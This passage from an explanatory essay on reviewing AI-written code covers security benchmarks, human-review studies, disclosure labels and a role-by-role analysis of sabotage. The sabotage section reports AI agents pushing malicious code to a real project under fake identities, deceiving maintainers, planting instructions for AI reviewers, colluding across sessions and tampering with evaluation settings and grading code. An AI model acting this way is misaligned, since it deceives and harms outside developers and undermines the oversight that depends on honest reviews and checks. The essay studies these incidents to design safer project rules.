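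The second benchmark, BaxBench, tests complete server programs by attacking them. With the requirements, the share of working programs that withstood every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), but the number rose by only one across all 28 tasks. On DualGauge, the number that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18 of 59, which could also be due to chance.

The AI's stricter code failed tests of ordinary behaviour more often. In one case, it required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register with "pass1". A maintainer would probably consider the code correct in that case. In other cases, the code was wrong. For example, one check rejected every valid expression. A project that adds security requirements should therefore expect some of its tests to fail, and somebody has to decide each time whether the test or the code is at fault.

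Farinha argues that a low security score can mean that nobody told the model what the program needed, rather than that the model couldn't write it. The same model did much better on DualGauge when given the requirements, which supports this. But requirements help only with what they cover. In one BaxBench task, none of the 41 requirements covered a search pattern that can keep a server busy for a very long time, and the program failed that attack. When a reminder named the weakness, the model wrote a program that withstood it. Farinha also wrote the manual and built the software, and ran each task only once per condition, so somebody else needs to confirm the size of the gain.

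### What a scanner's count measures

Andročec's figures are counts of scanner reports, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the reported flaws. Of 7,553 reports, Andročec set aside 832 as probable false alarms and counted the rest. About half of the counted reports came from a scan for signs such as missing security settings, which can matter but often don't expose data by themselves. A warning about an outside package may concern a part of the package that the application never uses.

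The counts also depend on the scanner. Tools that examine code without running it reported about seven findings per application in JavaScript and Python but only 0.6 in PHP, largely because the PHP tools checked for less. Scans of the running applications found almost the same number in all three languages, so the low PHP figure doesn't mean that the agents wrote much safer PHP.

Comparing counts before and after a change is more reliable if the scanners stay the same, as they did in this experiment. The security paragraph therefore probably removed many of the problems that scanners look for. But the count doesn't measure how many other flaws remained, so an application with fewer findings could still let any member cancel someone else's court booking.

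Researchers usually look for those flaws by reading the code. Sandoval and colleagues rejected scanners for their C programs because the scanners raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws, and Mousavi and colleagues knew of no tool that could find the OAuth mistakes in their study. Reading is slow, though. Three people spent a combined 66 hours on the C submissions and a few programs written by AI alone, about an hour per program. Egli and Balebako chose automatic analysis for their comparisons because it gives repeatable results, but acknowledge that it ignores a program's context.

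A successful attack is the clearest proof that a flaw is real. BaxBench tests programs this way, but it tries only one to four kinds of attack on each. DualGauge has an AI model judge the security results, and it passed two programs on every security test although neither had run properly. A scanner is a cheap way for the club to catch known mistakes in every change, but changes with a clean report still need review.

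### From writing to reviewing

Developers may not think to ask a coding agent for secure code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a task with Gemini's coding agent. Each task had a security risk, but the instructions did not mention security. None of the 14 developers mentioned it in their first request to the agent, although they had just been discussing it.

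Only two developers noticed a problem the task had not pointed out. One saw that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit any profile. Once the code worked, the other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent mentioned a type of attack the developer had not considered. The rest either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

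Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. On the booking page, a developer who types the query has to decide how the visitor's text gets into it, and may remember the placeholder then. If an agent writes the query, the developer sees a finished function that works, and has to notice that the placeholder is missing. People who write code by hand also forget, as Jost and colleagues found, but they have a chance to remember while writing and another while reviewing.

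The study had no group without AI, so it can't prove that AI caused the shift. The sample was small, and one participant admitted to accepting code that would not have been good enough at work. But the professionals in the Copilot study behaved much the same way. Mousavi and colleagues had told them that security would be assessed, yet only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot. All 88 solutions were insecure, but after the two tasks, the developers called their own solution insecure in only 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it.

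Seniority did not predict who noticed the flaws in the study by Bappy and colleagues. The two developers who noticed them either knew what to look for or had a habit of asking. This does not necessarily contradict the benefit of experience in the Gemini trial, because none of the 14 developers had more than five years of experience, and the group was too small to reveal a modest effect.

A project that lets AI write core code should therefore not rely on contributors to remember its security requirements in each prompt. It can list only the protections the program needs, along with approved packages, in a file that the agent reads before every task. After the code works, the contributor should ask for a separate security review. Mousavi and colleagues tried this on 38 saved Copilot sessions with the request "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices." Copilot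 corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the encryption standard was outdated or unspecified, but added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases. It did not mention several of the OAuth flaws.

The last check has to come from a person who knows how an attacker would use the page. How reliably people do this with AI's code is a question for other experiments. The project can help by asking the reviewer specific questions, such as where the visitor's text goes and whose data the request can reach, and by turning the answers into tests. For the booking page, one test should enter `x' OR '1'='1` as the booking code and check that the page returns no bookings. The club should require this test whether a person or an agent wrote the query.

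## What people catch when they check AI-written code

Most of the AI policies that Hora and Robbes found require a human in the loop. This rule reduces faults only if that person notices what the tests missed. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and all but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they read every line before running it, and 27% used unit tests. Most ran the code and looked at the output.

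### A coding agent with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people check AI-written code. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose code the researchers controlled. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed the supplied checks and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

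The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%), but the rate varied enormously from one defect to another:

| What the faulty code did | Defects fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 min |
| Dropped members who attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
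| Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
| Kept a member's first listed waitlist request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Ignored refunds when adding up charges | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 min |

The defect that only one person fixed was a single character. The function had to merge classes that overlap in the same room, but leave two classes separate if one starts exactly when the other ends. A simplified version for one room, with times in hours, could look like this:

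```python
def merge_slots(slots):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(slots):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(end, merged[-1][1])
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function correctly merges classes from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 into one slot from 9 to 12, and keeps classes from 9 to 10 and from 14 to 15 separate. Someone who tries both cases has tested an overlap and a gap, and may reasonably think the testing is done. But the function also merges classes from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 into one slot from 9 to 11, because it uses `<=` where it should use `<` and so counts a shared boundary as an overlap.

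The refund defect was much easier to find. A member with an approved charge of £20 and a refund of £20 should owe nothing, but the faulty code still reported £20. Most people who think of testing a refund will try something like that. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

### Where the checking broke down

Few participants simply trusted the supplied checks. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the recorded actions to see how far each person got:

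| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways, one of them by reading and editing the code directly. The largest drop came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code. In five others, they had the evidence but misread it. Requiring a person to "test the change" would therefore have done little to prevent most of the failures, since those people did test it.

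After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, people aimed their checks better and recognised more of what they saw, though they did not check more often. The feedback may have caused this, but practice could also have helped, and the study had no group without feedback for comparison. One participant described suspecting a trap after learning of a failure. Contributors to real projects rarely hear within the hour that they have missed something, so 28% may be closer to the rate in ordinary work. A project can at least tell contributors which faults they missed.

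A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the evidence for a drop is weak. If the drop is real, visible failures would do little to keep reviewers alert on projects whose agents are usually right, because a reviewer there may go weeks without seeing one.

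These numbers come from short functions with faults the researchers chose, and six other faults could have given a very different average. Only seven participants rated themselves advanced in Python. Some participants also said they checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes, so a maintainer of a payment system might do better. But a real change touches code the reviewer may not know, and the requirements seldom fit on one page.

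### Confidence, skill and time

Participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and seeing their results did not make the ratings noticeably more accurate. A maintainer therefore learns very little from a contributor's assurance that the code works.

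Asking how thoroughly someone checked may be a little more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, so a contributor who always claims to be thorough is not necessarily more thorough than one who doesn't.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no similar link to the share of defects fixed. A project choosing a reviewer should prefer someone who knows the language to someone who uses agents every day, though even the advanced programmers missed over two fifths of the defects.

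People who found a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. More time is also not enough by itself, since participants spent longer on the merged classes than on the refunds and did far worse on them.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar pattern when people reviewed a check on the code instead of the code itself. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was right. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In this study, more experienced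 programmers did no better.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion required a shared number to appear twice in the result if it appeared twice in the first list, so it failed on such inputs. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Suppose 10 of 100 AI-written assertions are wrong and reviewers judge them at these rates. They would accept about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, hardly better than the original 10%, and the reviewers would have rejected about 23 correct ones. In the experiment, older models wrote the assertions, which were dense lines of logic. A test such as `total_price(10) == 190` should be easier to judge because a reviewer only has to work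 out one price.

Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required led to worse judgements than exact ones, and they made people more confident than no explanation did. Pull requests by agents usually come with a fluent description, so a reviewer has reason to look at the requirement and the code first. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased the measured workload.

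### Whether an AI label changes the review

Projects that require contributors to disclose their use of AI may hope that reviewers will then look harder at the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI assistants were common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label rather than the code.

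Reviewers looked longer at labelled code if it was complex. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15, and 15 extra seconds on a 25-line one, an increase of 60%. For very short or simple code, the label made almost no difference. Their eye jumps stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, and conclude that the label made reviewers spend more time but not review more thoroughly.

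That conclusion depends on eye movements being a good measure of thoroughness, which is doubtful. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded gaze, and none of their measures reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the reviewers found. Their experiment therefore shows that a label attracts attention, but not whether that attention helps reviewers find faults.

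Two experiments gave different results on whether people check code better when they know that AI wrote it. In a 2024 laboratory study by Ningzhi Tang and colleagues, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 participants searched and verified more, and repaired the code better, when they knew that it came from AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept single revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The tasks may explain the difference, since a label could help people who have to repair the code more than people who only accept or reject it.

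Reviewers' own accounts are more dramatic. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human one. If doubts remained, 44% would block the AI-written change and 19% would block the human one. These are stated intentions, and the eye-tracking study suggests caution about them. Many of its participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, while 20 of the 32 said their approach did not change, but even they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

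The same label also led reviewers to look for different things, depending on whether they trusted AI. Those who distrusted it checked the logic, while those who trusted it expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency. The trusting reviewers could easily miss a `<=` that should be `<`.

### What a label does to the author

Contributors may hide their use of AI if they expect reviewers to think less of them. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers do, using 447 engineers at Microsoft who each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description mentioned AI and whether it named a junior or a very senior author. Mentioning AI did not detectably change the ratings of the code or the author, or the number of comments.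 However, reviewers rated identical code lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues discuss an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers considered AI-assisted engineers less competent, but the effect came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the note about AI, since the researchers did not check whether they had all noticed it. A project whose maintainers all use AI can probably require disclosure without much harm to honest contributors, though the harm may be greater in a project with many sceptics.

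Such a preference can have more effect when people choose between two fixes. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws in Java projects, with two patches for each. Participants chose the patch they thought was better and explained why. The researchers then told them a person had written one patch and AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, AI had written both, one by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

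Ninety-three people gave usable answers, for a total of 372 choices. When participants learned that "AI" had written the patch they preferred, they switched in 32 of 186 cases (17%). When they learned that a person had written it, they switched in 12 of 186 (6%). Those 12 switches show that some people change their minds whenever they get a second look, so the label itself accounts for only the difference of about 11 percentage points. That difference came entirely from the students, who switched 30 times when the label was "AI" and 10 times when it was a person. The 14 professionals switched twice in each condition, but the group is too small to rule out a modest effect.

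Both patches in each pair passed the tests for the flaw, and the researchers had checked by hand that they worked, so nobody who switched let a security flaw through. The experiment shows a preference for human work unrelated to its quality, but not whether labels help people reject bad patches. If the sports club received two repairs for its login page, one labelled as AI-written, an inexperienced reviewer might pick the other because of the label alone. The reviewer should write down which repair is better, and why, before looking at who or what wrote them.

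### Making the human check count

Disclosure is still useful because it tells a maintainer whom to ask about the code and helps the project trace problems later. But it is a weak way to make people careful, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. At a company where AI writes most of the code, marking the parts that nobody has read would be more informative.

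The label can also give reviewers useful information. In the eye-tracking experiment, it included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Some treated the prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it. One of them then asked whether the author had intended what the code did. But this check depends on how well the prompt is written. If the club's developer had asked for code that "merges overlapping classes", the prompt would not have specified how to handle classes that touch.

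Reviewers need stated requirements, but these are evidently not enough. Dissanayake's participants could open all of theirs with a click and still missed most of the silent defects. The useful step was turning a requirement into a test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether upper and lower case counted as the same, tried it and saw the code fail. Kaufman and Murali saw something similar when they asked ten programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 instances where a programmer judged an assertion to be wrong, the programmer had worked through an example that would break it. Judgements that relied on intuition were wrong 7 times out of 12.

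The best-supported aid is therefore a test that the reviewer thinks up. Participants in the agent experiment fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence that exposed it, and in 2 of the other 36. Part of this gap is inevitable, since people can hardly fix a defect they haven't seen, but it shows that reviewers need support in producing that evidence. Tests may also make the work less tiring. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who used tests to judge AI code reported less mental effort.

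A human-in-the-loop rule could then ask for more than a signature. Instead of "I have reviewed this code", the contributor would write down the case most likely to go wrong, the correct result and what the code returned:

> Classes 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 in the same room. Should give two slots. Gave one.

The contributor should write the correct result before running the code. In five tasks of the agent experiment, people looked at output that exposed the defect and did not notice it, and a defect is harder to miss when the right answer is already written down. Nobody has tested this form of the rule. It also can't help a contributor who never thinks of classes that touch, and someone could have an agent fill in all three parts. Still, a reviewer can quickly see whether the case is a serious one.

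Requiring a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. If two people as able as these participants checked the code separately, and their chances of finding each defect were independent, they would catch about 59% of the silent defects instead of 39%, averaged over the six tasks. But the merged classes would still get past both reviewers 84% of the time. One more test at the boundary would do more to catch that defect than several more reviewers.

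The evidence for setting aside review time is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned people more or less of it. It still makes sense to protect some, because people took 123 seconds on average to find a wrong assertion and 97 to accept one. Deciding which changes get that time is harder. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns this from experience. It asks for approval less often where a developer has approved similar changes before, and more often after refusals. That would spare people many interruptions, and in a test with simulated developers it asked at every point where a cautious one would have wanted it to. But an approval shows only that somebody was satisfied. If people confidently approve most silent defects, an agent that learns from approvals will ask less often in the places where they have been missing defects. For payments and logins, the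 club should set fixed points at which a person has to check, and not let a run of approvals remove them.

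## Deliberate sabotage, role by role

An honest mistake can land anywhere in a program, but a saboteur will prefer a place that nobody checks well. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed about 39% of silent defects on average, but only one person in 12 fixed the merged classes, the hardest of the six kinds. If all six kinds were equally common, about 60 of every 100 defects would get through. A saboteur who had seen those results would plant only merged classes, and about 92 of every 100 would get through.

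### Why average catch rates overstate protection

The same thing happens when a project has several checks of uneven quality. The figures below are invented. The last row is the script that packages each new version of the sports club's site. No test covers this script, and reviewers rarely read it closely.

| Part of the site | Tests miss | Review misses, of the rest | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
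| Refunds | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Court bookings | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Login | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Release script | 100% | 90% | 90% |

If accidental faults are spread equally across the four parts, the share that reaches users is the average of the last column, about 31%. A saboteur can plant faults in the part where they are most likely to reach users, so the share for planted faults is the largest number in the column, 90%.

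Suppose the club halves the share that review misses in the first three parts. The average falls to 27%, but the saboteur's chance stays at 90%. If the club instead reviews the release script as carefully as the login code, the average falls to 21% and the saboteur's chance to 50%. Better review reduces the saboteur's chance only when it covers the weakest part, and only until another part becomes the weakest.

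Real saboteurs don't know these percentages and may guess wrong, so the true figure probably lies between the average and the worst case. But an agent that can read the project's code can usually read its tests too, and see what they leave out.

Saboteurs can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting past the checks, ten attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A project can shut out a contributor after the first attempt, but this works only if the contributor can't come back under another name.

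### What each role would permit

| Role | Deliberate harm | Who else could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstormer | Recommends an unsafe design or library | The author, by checking the source; the reviewer, by asking for the reason |
| Test writer | Leaves out the test that would expose a flaw | A maintainer with a separate list of required cases |
| Reviewer | Approves a change that deserves refusal | The tests, a second reviewer or the maintainer |
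| Core author | Plants a flaw in the code that ships | The tests and the reviewer |

A dishonest core author can do harm alone, but a dishonest reviewer usually needs a harmful change to approve, and a dishonest test writer needs a flaw to leave uncovered. Either could wait for someone else's honest mistake, but would have little control over what that mistake was. The danger grows when one system holds two of these roles. For example, a system that is both core author and test writer can plant a flaw and leave out the test for it.

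The core author also leaves the most evidence, because the planted line stays in the project's history under the name of the account that submitted it. An undeserved approval looks the same as an ordinary oversight, and a missing test leaves no evidence. Bad advice is even harder to trace, since the record lists the person who followed it as the author. If the club keeps the short design notes suggested earlier for its dependencies, it can at least find out where a recommendation came from.

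### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. Seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of them an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

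In the worst run, a mistake in the instructions put the intended route into the network off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. The model then noticed that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine might download harmful code from a project there. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted a malicious pull request and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user.

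An outside developer ran other code from the same account in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, Mythos 5 created a second identity to vouch for the change. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that the model also called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused the change, and the run ended when the model used up its text allowance. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

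The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Its pull request was still sabotage, because the agent presented harmful code as an ordinary contribution. The mistaken instructions don't fully explain this behaviour, since AISI says agents acted similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Two people stopped the attack by being cautious, and AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped it. An AI reviewer might have been easier to influence. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs, and that in five of them Mythos 5 anticipated that AI would review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. When an AI reviewer reads text supplied by the contributor, its approval is therefore weaker evidence that the code is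 free of sabotage than that it is free of mistakes.

### What the replays found

Anthropic and AISI each restarted Mythos 5 from saved points in the run, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They could then change what the model had learned so far and see whether it behaved differently.

Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Such information made little difference once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays from the middle or end, and in 5% when the researchers edited the record to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum".

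In October, AISI (2026) published its own findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The details are in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious change, giving it a summary of its work so far. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm real people. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs.

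Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues find it troubling that the model ever ignored such a plain instruction, and 12% would be far too high for a payment system. But the instruction worked much better than the facts did. A project should tell an agent what it may not touch instead of expecting it to infer the limits from the circumstances, and should withhold the permissions it would need to cross them.

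The gap between the model's answers and its actions also matters for review, because a maintainer might ask an agent whether a change is safe and receive a sensible answer that has little connection with what the agent does next. A reviewer cannot rely on the agent's written reasoning either. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though many real developers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, and suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed a separate incident because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

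### Are newer models safer?

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders such as open-source maintainers. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
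| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly declined on principle, while GPT-5.5 mostly declined because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model that reasons as GPT-5.5 did might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

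Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better both here and in Anthropic's replays, where they began the attack in 0 to 13% of cases. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI instead says the newer models may have been cautious because they recognised that they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning.

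This suspicion that somebody is grading its conduct gives a model a reason to hold back that it would not have when working on an ordinary pull request for the sports club. Believing that the target is simulated, for example that the maintainer is part of a game, gives it an excuse to attack instead.

The data can't settle the dispute, because the newer models differ in both training and awareness. Comparing how the same model behaves with and without the suspicion that it is being tested would help. In November, cheema complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect. Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

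The rate for OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the latest rise. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently if the results were real. Replacing an agent's model with a newer one gives a project no good reason to relax its checks.

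### Who controls the checks

Agents have also interfered with the systems that judge them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them.

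According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents then built on the others' work to reach the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Changing the settings goes further than rewriting a failing test, because they can determine which tests count and what happens when one fails.

A software project also has settings like these, which control what tests run on a pull request, whether a failure blocks the merge, and whose approval counts. An agent that can edit them can disable the checks instead of passing them, whatever role the rule assigns it. The club should therefore let only maintainers change these settings, and it should run the required tests on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The same limits should apply to an agent that only writes tests or reviews code.

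Both incidents also weaken the case for having agents watch one another. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Running agents in separate sessions does not isolate them if they can write somewhere the others can read. A club that counts one agent's review as a check on another should at least make sure the two share no accounts or storage.

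### Trust earned in one role and spent in another

The best-known recent saboteur in open source was a person, or perhaps a group, rather than an AI. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to xz, a small compression program found on most Linux systems and maintained by a single volunteer. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that development was slow and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and could then publish releases.

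Two releases of xz in early 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that could have let an attacker take control of machines through their remote login service. Part of the code was in files that looked like test data. In March, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. Most Linux users had not yet received these releases.

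A reviewer who approved Jia Tan's early changes would usually have been right, because they were useful. But the reviewer could not have told from them what the same account would do once it could publish releases. The case also shows that tests are not always a safe place to start a contributor or an AI system, because test files can affect the released software.

A good record is even weaker evidence for an AI agent. Jia Tan spent more than two years building trust, while an agent could produce a similar number of useful changes in days. The company behind an agent can also replace the model without changing the account's name. If the club's agent has written 200 correct help pages, that is a reason to let it write more. Permission to approve changes to the login code should depend on evidence from reviewing such changes. Only people should have permission to merge or publish, however good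 the agent's record is.

### How much evidence there is for each role

The best measurements are for the core author, since AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code. But its agents were outsiders in hacking exercises, so the club can't infer from their rates how often an agent would sabotage a routine repair. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes experiments that are closer to ordinary employment. The agent worked on a fictional project at an AI company and could secretly change the work itself. Several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done.

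There is good evidence that agents will change tests or settings to improve their own scores, and the AISI runs include attempts to influence a review from outside. Three other risks are inferred only from what each role allows: a test writer could leave out a test to protect a planted flaw, a reviewer could dishonestly approve a change, and a brainstormer could deliberately recommend something harmful. These inferences identify where a project would be exposed, but give no basis for estimating how often sabotage would happen.

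### Is sabotage too rare to matter?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring deliberate sabotage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of research. Anthropic already knew of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, which found the same four and no others as severe. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

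Four in 481 million is not the chance that an agent will plant a flaw, though, because Claude looked through only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The search would have missed a subtle flaw in a program written without it. Sabotage that works also tends to go uncounted, as xz nearly did. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its new models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

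Even a small risk can justify a precaution that takes little time. Suppose the club merges 500 changes a year, one in 10,000 contains a planted flaw that gets through, and each such flaw takes 1,000 hours to put right. The expected loss is 50 hours a year. If keeping agents from merging changes or editing the required tests takes 5 hours a year, it saves time overall if it prevents more than a tenth of that loss. A second human review of every change, at an hour each, would take 500 hours a year and would not be worth it for this purpose even if it prevented all sabotage.

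The numbers are invented, and a project that millions of people depend on would have far more to lose than the club. But the objection is persuasive against expensive measures aimed only at sabotage. It is much weaker against separating the author from the checks. A project already has reason to do that because of honest mistakes, and it would also limit what a human saboteur could do.

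## Writing and testing the rule: a worked example

Suppose the sports club publishes its booking code as an open-source library, and a few hundred other clubs build their sites on it. Six volunteers maintain the library and receive about 100 pull requests a month, many from people who use coding agents. The volunteers decide to write their own AI policy instead of copying a ready-made one. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* offers four, ranging from one that allows any use of AI to one that forbids all of it, but the terms it lists don't vary with the part of the code a change affects, so the login code and the help pages would have the same rule.

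### Sorting the code by harm

For each part of the library, they ask what a bad fault would do and how soon somebody would notice. This gives four groups:

- **Help pages and examples** (about 30 changes a month). A mistake confuses people until somebody reports it.
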